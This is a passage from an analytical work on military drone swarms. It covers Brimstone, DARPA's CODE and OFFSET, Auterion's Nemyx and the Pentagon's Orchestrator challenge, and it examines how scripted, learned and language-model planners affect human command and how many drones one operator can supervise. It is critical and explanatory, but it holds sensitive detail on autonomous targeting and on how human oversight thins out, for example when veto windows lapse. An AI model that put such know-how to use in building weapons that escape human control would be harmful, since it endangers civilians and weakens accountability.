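Brimstone is a British anti-tank missile that entered service in 2005. A jet can carry twelve, and in a salvo the missiles spread themselves over several targets, which makes them look like a small swarm.

Accounts differ on how the missiles avoid doubling up. In RUSI's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, the analyst Justin Bronk says they "communicate between each other". A scientist quoted in Dstl's *£3.5-million investment for smarter missile systems*, a 2021 notice from the UK defence ministry's laboratory, said that current missiles could communicate with the launch platform but not with each other.

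The Royal Air Force's own description fits the laboratory's account better. According to Mulholland (2006), in *The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon*, each missile in a salvo fired at a column is numbered by release order and attacks the target with the same number. For a wider area, each missile calculates its own search zone from the target position and the release order. Neither method requires the missiles to exchange data in flight.

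The Straits Times' *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare* (2026) describes the numbering as an order of priority, with the first missile taking the most important target. Mulholland's slides instead describe a count along a column, where the third vehicle need not be the third most important. If the second missile's radar misses the lead vehicle, a simple count would send that missile to the third vehicle, which the third missile is also attacking.

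In May 2013 the manufacturer, MBDA, fired three Brimstones at five boats on a Scottish range. According to the company's account, reported in *Brimstone Sea Spear Strikes Surface Targets In Salvo Test* (Carey, 2013), each missile found and engaged its own target from four to five kilometres. One button push launched the salvo, and according to Army Recognition's *MBDA's BRIMSTONE Simultaneously Destroys Multiple Attack Craft In Salvo Firing* (2013), nobody had to designate each boat, so the operator apparently did not choose which three boats to attack.

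Brimstone fits none of Scharre's four designs well. People divide the work before launch, and each missile carries out its share independently. On the better-supported account, it is therefore not a swarm. MBDA's newer Orchestrike software would change that. FlightGlobal reported in 2024 that four linked missiles in a simulator reassigned targets when one was lost, so that the highest-priority target always stayed covered. The missiles treated one as lost when its radio went silent. A missile that is jammed but still flying also goes silent, so this rule could send two missiles at one target and none at another.

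### CODE

In its Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment programme, or CODE, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tried to keep a group of aircraft working after it lost contact with people. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact with its operator went back to its last programmed mission. Its behaviour was predictable, but it could not respond to a launcher that had appeared since.

DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes three weeks of tests in Arizona with up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. A human mission commander gave them objectives and supervised the start. The testers then cut or degraded communications and satellite navigation, and the aircraft kept searching for targets and engaging them in simulation, including "pop-up" targets that were not in the original plan. In a final demonstration in February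 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs (DARPA, 2019).

CODE combines two of the designs. The commander sits at the top of a hierarchy while the link works, and the aircraft divide the work among themselves when it fails. DARPA does not say which method the aircraft used to reach agreement, or how much contact they kept with one another after losing the commander. If they kept some, the test is weaker evidence of how they would perform under jamming than "communications were offline" suggests.

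Both accounts come from DARPA, and neither gives the number of targets the aircraft missed or attacked twice. The real aircraft also had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to use the software. Even so, CODE is a good example of a group that continues without new orders, which is one of the five tests of command. When a pop-up target appeared during an outage, the commander had authority over the attack but could not have stopped it.

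### Nemyx

Auterion (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026, at Camp Blanding in Florida, one operator used its Nemyx software to coordinate three drones with live warheads, which destroyed three separate targets. The operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation, keeping the drones out of each other's way and the final approach.

According to the Polish technology site Chip.pl, Nemyx runs on every drone, and each drone will still pursue its task if it loses all contact with the operator. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told The Economist, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that the drones attack in priority order and that another drone takes over if one is lost. This would be coordination in flight, unlike Brimstone's numbering.

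The published accounts do not show that the test used either feature. None mentions a lost drone or a severed link. Three drones can be paired with three targets in only six ways, and Auterion does not say whether the operator or the software chose the pairing. If the operator chose it, the group made no decision about targets.

Smaller details are also uncertain. Auterion says the strikes were simultaneous, but The Economist describes the Pentagon's video as showing drones hitting targets in quick succession. Auterion's website says that service members "observed" the test, but the version of the announcement in Autonomy Global's *Swarm Forge Program* (2026) says they "conducted" it, so it is unclear whether the operator was a soldier or worked for a company.

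### Why testing is hard

Testers can check each drone's rules and still not know what the group will do. With eight drones there are 56 possible one-way messages in each round, and since each may or may not arrive, a single round has about 72 quadrillion possible delivery patterns. Hälterlein (2025) writes in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* that a swarm which copies nature also takes on nature's risks, because small interactions can add up to behaviour that nobody can predict from what the group did before.

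A mock air battle in California, described in Scharre's *Army of None*, shows this on a small scale. Researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School flew ten drones against ten, with real manoeuvres and simulated shots. Both teams had identical aircraft and the same simple program, which steered each drone into a firing position against an enemy. The three rounds ended 4–2, 3–3 and 7–4. The rules favoured neither side, so the differences came from how each fight happened to unfold.

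More runs would show the spread of outcomes, but detecting rare failures takes many runs. To be 95% confident that a swarm does something dangerous in fewer than one mission in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 missions without a failure. Simulation is the only affordable way to run that many, and it helps only if the simulated radio, weather and enemy are realistic.

Simulations of small groups can also hide how suddenly a larger group's behaviour changes. In 1995 the physicist Tamás Vicsek and colleagues measured emergence in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*. Their simulated particles used only the alignment rule, with some random error added to each turn. The researchers scored the group from 0, for movement in all directions, to 1, for movement in a single direction. The score stayed near 0 when the error was large, and the group began to move together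 when the error fell below a critical level. The change looked gradual, but in 2004 Guillaume Grégoire and Hugues Chaté simulated larger groups and found a sudden jump, which the smaller groups had blurred.

Particles are much simpler than drones, but the result suggests that a swarm of 200 may not behave like a swarm of 20, and that slightly worse sensors may make a formation much worse.

### Who decided?

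Suppose the captain's drones follow only local rules, keeping apart from one another and moving towards heat. At twenty past five they all cross the valley towards the burning launcher, leaving the road unwatched. No drone compared the road with the launcher, and none received a message to leave, so it is hard to say who decided to abandon the convoy.

One answer is that the decision is too dispersed to trace. With complete logs, engineers could replay every turn and explain how the drones ended up on the far slope, but they would not find a moment when any drone or person chose the launcher over the road. Hälterlein reports widespread scepticism that anyone can develop and use military swarms while preserving human accountability.

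This argument is much weaker for distributed agreement. A committee can reach a decision that no member had in mind beforehand, and its minutes still show how its members voted. A log of bids would similarly show how a group of drones reached its decision. So the lack of a central planner does not by itself make a decision untraceable.

The other answer is that whoever chose the rules and launched the group made the decision. In the mock air battle, the winning commander could only choose whether his drones would wait, follow, attack or land, and then start them. "I pushed the button," he joked after the 7–4 win. He started the fight but had no further part in the result. Likewise, someone wrote a rule about heat but none about the road, and the captain launched the drones with those rules.

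The people who chose the swarm's rules didn't choose the result, and may not have foreseen it. A gunner doesn't choose where each shell lands either, but the strike is still the gunner's decision. However, the gunner has a table showing how widely shells scatter, because armies have measured it. People who launch a swarm can knowingly accept its range of behaviour only if somebody has measured that range, and four demonstration runs are far too few to measure it.

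The second answer is still the better guide to responsibility, though legal responsibility is a separate matter. That answer does not imply that the captain chose to leave the road. The group had the discretion to do so, even though no single drone did. The five tests of command therefore have to be applied to the group, because checking the eight drones one at a time would show only that each kept its distance and flew towards heat.

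## Scripted, learned and language-model planners

Someone wrote the rule that sent the captain's drones towards heat. Engineers can write a whole planner that way, specifying what it should do in each situation. They can also train a program by trial and error until it behaves well enough, or have a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, work out a plan from the order. Many systems mix these methods. The choice affects how much people can know about a group's behaviour before launch, and who decides what an order means.

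### A behaviour tree, node by node

The usual form of script is the behaviour tree. Game programmers developed it to run computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted it. A small tree for one of the captain's armed drones might look like this:

- Fallback
  - Sequence: Is the battery below 20%? Then fly home.
  - Sequence: Has the group controller assigned a launcher? Is it outside the village zone? Has the captain approved? Then attack.
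  - Search the assigned strip.

A sequence and a fallback both work through their items in order. The sequence stops at the first item that does not succeed, and the fallback stops at the first that does not fail. The program starts again from the top several times a second.

At five o'clock the battery is at 80%, so the answer to the first question is no. That sequence fails, and the fallback tries the attack sequence. This fails too because no launcher has been found yet, so the drone searches its strip.

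At twelve minutes past, the group controller assigns the drone a target, a launcher outside the village zone. The captain hasn't approved the attack, so the sequence fails at its third condition and the drone goes back to searching, which may take it out of sight of the launcher. A more careful programmer would have added a step to keep the launcher in view. Once the approval arrives, the drone attacks. If the battery drops to 19% during the approach, the first sequence takes over and the drone turns for home, still carrying its warhead.

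The order of the branches is therefore a ranking of goals. In this tree, saving the drone comes before destroying the launcher, and anyone who wants the opposite priority can swap the first two lines.

A reviewer can also check every case. The four yes-or-no questions have 16 possible combinations of answers. The drone goes home in eight of them, searches in seven and attacks in one. Twenty questions would have about a million combinations, which a computer could still check. But this check covers only the tree's logic. If the recognition software mistakes a tractor for a launcher, the tree will send the drone at the tractor. The drone will also attack a launcher whose crew is surrendering, because the tree contains no question about surrender.

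### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning produces a *policy*, a function that takes in the current situation and returns an action. The policy is usually a neural network, which computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the policy flies badly at first in a simulator. The simulator awards points, perhaps for getting behind an opponent, and deducts them for crashing. A training program adjusts the weights so that actions followed by high scores become more likely, and repeats this over a very large number of flights.

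Designers usually count later points for less than immediate ones. The policy learns to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ the reward for the next, and γ a number slightly below 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the policy makes ten decisions a second. A reward ten seconds away then counts for 37% of its value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.2%.

That may suit a dogfight, but it would be disastrous for the captain's convoy. If the only penalty for leaving the road unwatched comes when the convoy gets there fifteen minutes later, discounting reduces it to almost nothing. With one decision every ten seconds and the same γ, the penalty would keep about 40% of its value. An engineer could set γ and the decision interval without thinking of them as a judgement about how much the future of a mission matters.

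### The X-62A

The best-known flights by learned policies took place in the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for experiments. They followed a DARPA simulator contest in August 2020, in which a program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which a real aircraft would have to estimate. The program also made head-on gun attacks, which human pilots avoid in training because of the risk of collision.

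DARPA says its teams then flew the X-62A 21 times and changed more than 100,000 lines of its flight-critical software between December 2022 and September 2023. In September 2023 the aircraft fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, closing to within 2,000 feet at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA did not publish who won. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A had a switch to disengage the software, but DARPA says they never had to use it during the dogfights.

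The flights are good evidence that policies trained in simulation can fly a real jet near another aircraft, but weak evidence about command, because the X-62A had no group to divide among tasks and people had set the goal of the fight before takeoff.

Later work has moved to longer ranges and more aircraft. DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme is aimed at combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range. In May and June 2025, the German company Helsing's Centaur software flew a Saab Gripen E in simulated long-range combat. According to Saab, it manoeuvred the aircraft and signalled to the pilot when to fire. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, now supplies mission software for one of the US Air Force's prototype uncrewed jets.

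### From a sentence to a flight plan

A language model can take an order that nobody anticipated in that wording. In the reconnaissance system that Sautenkov and colleagues built, the operator types a sentence such as "I need to check the houses; one of them might be on fire". The software then goes through these steps:

1. A language model at the ground station writes short programs, runs them and reads the results before writing the next.
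2. A second model, which can interpret images, marks up to 15 places to inspect on an old aerial map. The software discards its answer if several of the supposed buildings stand in an evenly spaced line, because the model has probably invented them.
3. Fixed code divides these places among the drones. It starts with the farthest and gives each to the drone whose route will stay shortest.
4. As each drone flies, a small model checks a picture every 16 metres and estimates the probability that it shows the incident.

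The researchers ran 255 simulated missions with one to five drones, using models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The drones found the incident in 244 missions, or 95.7%. Car crashes were the hardest to find, with 11 successes in 15 missions. Five drones took 363 seconds on average, against 505 for one. The saving was limited because every drone had to fly to the area and back.

Five of the eleven failures happened in planning, when the model marked no place near the incident. In the other six, a drone flew over the incident but did not report it. An operator who knew the area might have caught the planning failures by looking at the proposed map before launch, but could not have foreseen the other six from that map.

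The standard for success was also lenient. A mission succeeded if at least one reported picture showed the incident, and the drones typically reported 37 pictures per mission, many of which didn't show it. The simulation left out wind, obstacles and battery limits. UAV-CodeAgents (2025), an earlier system by some of the same researchers, had a 93% success rate on fire-detection missions when they limited how much the model's output could vary.

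Outdoor tests have produced much less data. Scout AI (2026), a Californian company, says its Fury software turned a commander's objective into coordinated action by a ground vehicle and several drones, on real terrain and with no script or manual control. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, when one drone identified the target vehicle, Fury redirected the others and arranged their next actions. NextGen Defense adds that Fury verifies plans before assigning roles. The company's account includes a video but no success rate, so outsiders cannot tell how many attempts the successful run took.

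Fury also gives each vehicle its task in plain language, according to Uncrewed Systems. If so, software interprets the mission twice, once when Fury processes the commander's order and again when each vehicle processes Fury's. Uncrewed Systems describes the human operator as "in the loop for supervision", but an operator who only supervises would be "on the loop".

### What people can check, and what goes wrong

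| | Behaviour tree | Learned policy | Language-model planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect before use | Every branch | The reward and the test results, since the weights mean little to a reader | Each plan, once the model has written it |
| Typical failure outside design conditions | Follows its branches even when they no longer make sense | Chooses a poor action with high confidence | Writes a plausible plan based on a misreading or an invention |
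| Interpretation of orders | Almost none, since the operator picks from set options | Almost none, since designers fixed the goal in training | More, the vaguer the order |

Inspecting one plan from a language model reveals little about the next. Sautenkov and colleagues note that language models give different outputs from run to run, but they ran each configuration only once, so their results cannot show how often the same sentence would produce a different plan.

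Learned parts can also fail for reasons that seem trivial to a person. Grosvenor and colleagues give the example of a vision system trained on summer pictures, which may behave differently once the leaves change colour. They warn that a model can give wrong outputs with high confidence in conditions it was not trained on, so its confidence cannot serve as the safety check.

Their system uses the language model only to translate a person's intent into structured records in which every quantity has a unit. The rules engine, which has the veto, works from those records. This makes it much harder to mistake a height in feet for one in metres, but it helps less when the error is in the meaning of the order.

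### "Secure the ridge, keep losses low"

If the captain gives that order, "secure" could mean watching the ridge, destroying every weapon on it, or keeping everyone off it until the convoy has passed. "Losses" could mean drones, soldiers or villagers. The order also doesn't specify where the ridge ends or how low losses must be.

To isolate the question of whose losses count, suppose the planner can search from low or high altitude. The drones would come under fire if they flew low, but flying higher to keep them safer would raise the chance of missing a launcher from 5% to 25%. A missed launcher would kill two soldiers on average.

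| Search | Expected drones lost | Expected soldiers killed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3 | 0.1 |
| High | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The group should fly high if "losses" means drones and low if it means soldiers. If it means both, flying low is better only when a soldier's life is worth more than 6.25 drones. The captain would surely value a soldier's life far above that, but the order doesn't mention soldiers. A planner that read "losses" as equipment would send the drones high and still be following the order as given. The rules engine would allow either search, since both stay within every fixed limit.

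With a behaviour tree, the captain couldn't give this order and would have to interpret the situation personally, choosing "search low" or "search high" from a menu. With a learned policy, the designers would have settled the trade-off between drones and soldiers when they set the rewards, perhaps years earlier. A language model settles it on the spot, and unless it reports how it interpreted the order, the captain may never learn that there was a choice. The captain has the same authority in all three cases, but the language model has discretion that the menu left to the captain.

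Human subordinates interpret vague orders too, and the US Army's doctrine depends on their doing so. A lieutenant told to "keep losses low" will assume this mainly means losses of people. A language model may well do the same, since it has learned from a lot of human writing. But the lieutenant has also trained with the captain who gave the order, attended the briefing, and will have to answer for the result.

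Soldiers often repeat an order back to check that they have understood it, and software could do the same with a message such as "Searching low to protect the convoy. Expect to lose three drones." This would return the choice to the captain and take only a few seconds. But the model can only flag ambiguities it has detected, and it cannot reach the captain when the radio link is down.

### The Orchestrator challenge

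The Pentagon is now paying companies to build software that takes orders this way. On 13 January 2026 it launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator challenge, with prizes of up to $100 million. An orchestrator is a group controller that handles vehicles of different makes and types and takes orders in plain language or another simple form. The organisers were the US Navy, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US armed forces.

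Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, then DAWG's director, said in the announcement by DIU (2026) that orders should express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", without operators "clicking through menus or programming behaviors". In other words, he wanted to do away with the interface that would have made the captain choose between "search low" and "search high". He also said that the human, whom he called the ethical decision maker, must always understand what the system is doing and why.

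Companies had until 25 January to apply. The competition runs in stages called sprints, each harder than the last, and a company that fails one is eliminated. According to Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’*, those selected had to be ready for the first sprint within ten days of being notified.

The sample orders DIU gave companies leave much less open than Donovan's description does. One order, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", has one correct result. Another tells the vehicles to hold position and save their batteries "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo", so the software has to decide what counts as a threat.

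DIU also told companies to expect lost connections. The software must show operators realistically what they can and cannot reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible, because a captain whose screen still shows eight responsive drones might delay an order, believing it can go out later. AI Spectrum India's *the us defence announces 100m prize for ai orchastrator*, a second-hand account, adds that DIU wanted voice orders converted into a common command format and logs good enough for later review.

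The Pentagon has not published a list of entrants in its drone swarm competition, so most public information about them comes from Bloomberg's reporting. *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted in the Los Angeles Times, describes a successful bid led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition. Applied Intuition would supply the operator's interface, Sierra Nevada Corporation would integrate the parts, and Noda AI would provide the orchestration software that controls the drones. OpenAI did not submit its own bid, but two successful bids included its open-source model.

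Two unnamed people said OpenAI's technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. Some defence officials also thought it important to limit generative AI to translation. However, a graphic in the bid describes the software's role as command and control, which seems broader than translation, and places it inside a box labelled "Orchestrator" between the operator and the machines.

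Even if the companies keep to the limit, how much it restricts the model depends on the orders. The model has almost nothing to decide when it translates "Move all USV pods 5 kilometers east", one of the Pentagon's examples (a USV is an uncrewed boat). But to translate "secure the ridge, keep losses low", it might have to choose whether to risk drones or soldiers, even though another company's program would then assign the drones.

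NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, also from Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX and xAI made another successful bid, and that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, applied but was not selected. Anthropic's proposal was broader than OpenAI's reported role, since Claude would also have helped coordinate the fleet. One person familiar with the proposal said Claude would have made no targeting or weapons decisions. The company reportedly did not think the work crossed its red line against fully autonomous weapons, because a person could still watch the system and stop it.

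The contest has five phases, starting with software alone and then moving to real vehicles. Later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". If "termination" means the end of an attack, a program that began by converting speech into instructions would eventually run the mission through to the strike.

How much discretion such a system appears to have can depend on who describes it. The narrator of a Pentagon video released the day after the launch says that in a test on 8 January a leader drone "will identify what needs to be hit" before three others attack. Auterion, which supplied the software, told Breaking Defense that a human operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. The leader drone may only have located targets that a person had already chosen, which would be much less discretion than the narrator describes.

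On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) follows the announcement closely. In it, Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who helps run the Pentagon's work on uncrewed systems, says that the Orchestrator "places the operator at the center of autonomous operations".

According to ExecutiveGov, evaluators tested each entry live and considered whether it reduced the operator's workload and could work with different vehicles. The Pentagon says it will publish the results when the competition ends. By early December it had published none, although Bloomberg had reported in February that the contest would last six months. There are no public figures yet for how often any entrant's software misunderstood an order.

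### Project Agincourt

Strasiser is also chief operating officer of Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched on 30 September 2026. The project is meant to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters for the US military's drones led by a four-star officer. This would be a command in the ordinary legal sense, with people holding the authority.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a memo of 30 November that sets the timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The memo also orders guidance on careers in robotics. DIU's *Autonomous Warfare* describes an earlier, smaller step, in which Hegseth created a subordinate command for autonomous warfare.

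Vincent writes that the new command requires authorisation by statute. According to the National Law Review, however, the president can create it under existing powers and notify Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar body, the Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command, with narrower buying powers.

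## How many vehicles one person can supervise

An operator who can tell a whole group of drones to search a ridge spends less time on each drone than one who has to draw every route, and so can supervise more of them. Researchers and manufacturers report ratios from four drones per person to well over a hundred. The range is wide mainly because the operators tested were doing different jobs.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

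The usual measure comes from Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. *Interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working acceptably again, including the time it takes to understand the problem. *Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively:

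fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a drone can search by itself for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. During those 60 seconds the operator can help four other drones, so the fan-out is 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5.

Five drones at 15 seconds each fill the whole 75-second cycle, leaving the operator no spare time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people did markedly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Three drones would keep this operator busy 60% of the time, and a fourth would raise that to 80%.

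The formula also assumes that the operator turns to each drone the moment it needs help. In practice a drone may have to wait, either because the operator is busy with another one or because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With 15 seconds of waiting, the example becomes 60 ÷ 30 + 1 = 3. The drones are as capable as before, but the operator can handle two fewer of them.

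A high fan-out is not always a good sign. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot can be left alone for longer if it moves more slowly. They also found that neglect time depends on trust, since people who distrust a robot step in sooner. People who trust a robot too much will therefore appear to have a higher fan-out. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a 2025 dissertation, attributes the over-optimistic predictions of older models to this mixing of robot ability and human behaviour, and splits neglect time into separate parts for each.

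### Four simulated drones

Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, nine of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. In three versions of the software, they also armed and fired the weapons. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the participant vetoed it within 30 seconds.

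Drones waited an average of 264 seconds for the participant to notice that they needed help, compared with 35 seconds in a queue behind other drones. This suggests that faster controls would have helped much less than better warnings. In the busier sessions, counting the waiting time cut the estimated fan-out by 36% to 67%. The most automated version had the smallest cut, 36%, so even there participants missed drones that needed help.

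Only three people used each version, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so few. The sessions also ran several times faster than a real mission. Still, the experiment shows how an estimate can go wrong if it leaves out human inattention.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

Most early experiments suggested that one person could supervise only a small number of vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell list simulations in which one person controlled between one and twelve aircraft, or up to eight ground vehicles. Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that the earlier research had focused on ground robots, which must deal with kerbs and other barriers that aircraft often avoid.

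DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme then tried much larger groups, holding its final exercise in November 2021 in a US Army training town at Fort Campbell. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* Two commanders, both from the team that built the system, took turns running a swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. An algorithm estimated their workload from measurements of mental, spoken, auditory and physical effort, combined with a model of visual effort. It classed 3.2% of 12,181 estimates as overload.

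In Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, Adams says the commanders crossed the overload threshold frequently, "but just for a few minutes at a time". The low average is only partly reassuring, because overload is probably most likely when the most is happening. A few minutes would also be a long time in the captain's valley, where the convoy is fifteen minutes away.

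The commanders could handle so many robots largely because they did not direct each one individually. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan in phases. During the mission, a commander could start a phase or order a tactic, such as inspecting the outside of a building. A program called the dispatcher, which was a group controller in the sense used here, could then pick nearby robots with the right equipment. The robots planned their own routes, and drones with low batteries could swap out automatically. One mission began with six sub-swarms, so the commander's span of control was perhaps closer to six than to a hundred.

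The exercise also made identification easy. Printed tags stood in for fighters, civilians and bombs, and a robot that read a tag looked up what it represented, so nobody had to judge whether a person was armed. The swarm could include virtual vehicles, which the commander controlled like real ones. According to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023), the team designed its system for up to 250 vehicles but had only 183 real ones for the final exercise.

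Northrop Grumman led the other team. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, report that one user controlled 174 vehicles at the same event. But that user had help. The team divided the human work into five roles, based partly on how much responsibility one person could handle without overload:

- A commander set objectives and made the plan.
- An operator turned the plan into tactics for the swarm.
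- A health engineer watched the network and fixed faulty robots.
- An operations officer managed launches, recovery and safety.
- Support staff maintained the vehicles in the field.

The ratio of 174 vehicles to one person therefore includes only the operator at the screen, and the operation as a whole needed many more people. Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures. They compare the role of the commander, who gave no orders to the swarm, to that of a platoon or company leader.

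### FleetScape and the limit near ten

In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots wore a headset that displayed a miniature city on a virtual table. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones in separate seven-minute sessions. The drones inspected five buildings on their own, while the pilots launched recharged drones, changed routes and took over when a drone lost its satellite position or came too close to something. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked questions such as which buildings had drones working on them and how many drones had stopped.

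| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered by the group | 198 | 382 | about 480 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the limit was around ten drones, which agrees with a fan-out they had calculated beforehand. In trial runs, a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and each interaction averaged about 24.8 seconds. They divided the first number by the second, using a version of the formula from Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out*, and got 10.6. They call this an upper bound because slow radio links and greater danger would lengthen each interaction in the real world.

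The table supports more than one limit, though. The pilots' awareness of the drones' status fell mostly between five and ten drones, so anyone worried about collisions might set the limit well below ten. Total work was still rising at fifteen drones. Each drone covered less at that size, which may be partly because the buildings had only 532 points to inspect. With only six pilots, none of these differences is very reliable.

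The pilots disagreed too. One said he would be comfortable with five drones in the real world, that ten would be "pushing it", and that he would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Others preferred ten, and one enjoyed covering more of the city with fifteen.

### When the group changes size

Fleet sizes stayed fixed within each FleetScape session, but a group in combat will shrink as it loses drones. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of simulated swarms and varied the number of drones between clips. One coloured drone vanished in each clip, and the participants reported its colour and rated their workload.

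When a swarm shrank slightly, people tended to report a higher workload than when they had already been watching a swarm of the smaller size. When it grew slightly, they tended to report the same workload or a lower one. This pattern disappeared after larger changes, which the researchers interpret as a kind of mental reset. Accuracy changed little after small changes in swarm size but fell after large increases.

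If this result carried over to the valley, a captain whose group had shrunk from eight drones to six would find those six harder to watch than if there had been six from the start. That is far from certain, because the participants only watched short clips and gave no orders. Hunt and colleagues also say that software could do most such monitoring.

### Soldiers and police officers

Less has been published about the people involved in field trials. Dstl reports that the British Army completed eight weeks of experiments in 2026 with a swarm of eight drones for tasks such as reconnaissance. Two industry groups supplied competing versions, and soldiers now have the system. Dstl does not say how many people supervised the eight drones or how hard they found it. The Pentagon has not published workload figures from its Orchestrator challenge either.

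In US civil airspace, the approved ratio is much lower than OFFSET's. According to *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by the drone maker Skydio, the Federal Aviation Administration gave approval in September 2025 for one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four drones. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more public safety agencies followed. These drones generally fly below 200 feet or close to a structure, where they are unlikely to meet crewed aircraft.

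Skydio says the FAA requires applicants to show how a pilot can supervise several aircraft without reducing safety. To meet that requirement, Skydio relies on software that flies the routes, handles emergencies and lets the pilot pause or recall all the drones with one click. The limit of four drones is for flights over a real city, where a falling drone could kill someone, and does not measure how many drones a person can follow. In one of Skydio's examples, the second drone is only on its way to replace one with a low battery.

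### Piloting, monitoring, approving and setting goals

How much another drone adds to the supervisor's workload depends on the job. These numbers therefore don't belong on one scale, and the difference between four drones and 174 doesn't show that people have improved.

| The person's job | What one more drone adds |
|---|---|
| Piloting each drone | Almost a full person's work |
| Steering the whole group as one body | Little, if the group still fits through the gaps |
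| Monitoring each drone | One more thing to watch |
| Approving each attack | One more review every time that drone attacks |
| Setting goals for groups | Little, unless it creates another group |

*Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (Chen, Giannoli and Floreano, 2026) shows how steering a group differs from piloting each drone. Fourteen people guided 15 simulated drones through an obstacle course by leaning, turning their heads and moving their hands. They controlled only five things: forward movement, sideways movement, height, direction of view and the spacing between drones. These controls would be the same for 150 drones, although the larger swarm would be harder to get through a gate.

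People may also have to supervise drones while doing another job. A fighter pilot who directs uncrewed jets does so while flying, and the captain in the valley is also responsible for a convoy. In FleetScape, supervising the drones was the pilots' only task.

### Twenty-five approvals

The time an operator spends approving attacks grows in proportion to the number of attacks, even if the drones need no other help. Suppose a large group finds 25 targets at once and the operator needs 20 seconds to examine each one. Examining them all would take eight minutes and twenty seconds. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour would travel about four kilometres before the operator reached the last request.

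A single operator would have to review each target in 2.4 seconds to finish in one minute. If each review took 20 seconds, meeting that deadline would take nine operators. An operator who stayed under the 70% limit would average only about two reviews a minute.

Under a veto system, an attack goes ahead if the operator runs out of time to review it, whereas a system that requires approval would block it. If 25 requests arrived at once, each with the 30-second window from Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, the operator would finish examining only one target before the windows closed. The other 24 attacks would proceed without a full review, even though a person was "on the loop" throughout.

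The operator could instead approve all 25 targets as a batch, but would then be trusting the software's classification of them, perhaps after checking a few. This may be reasonable for 25 missile launchers in an empty desert, but it would be much harder to justify for 25 vehicles on a road that refugees are also using.

### Trusting the suggestion

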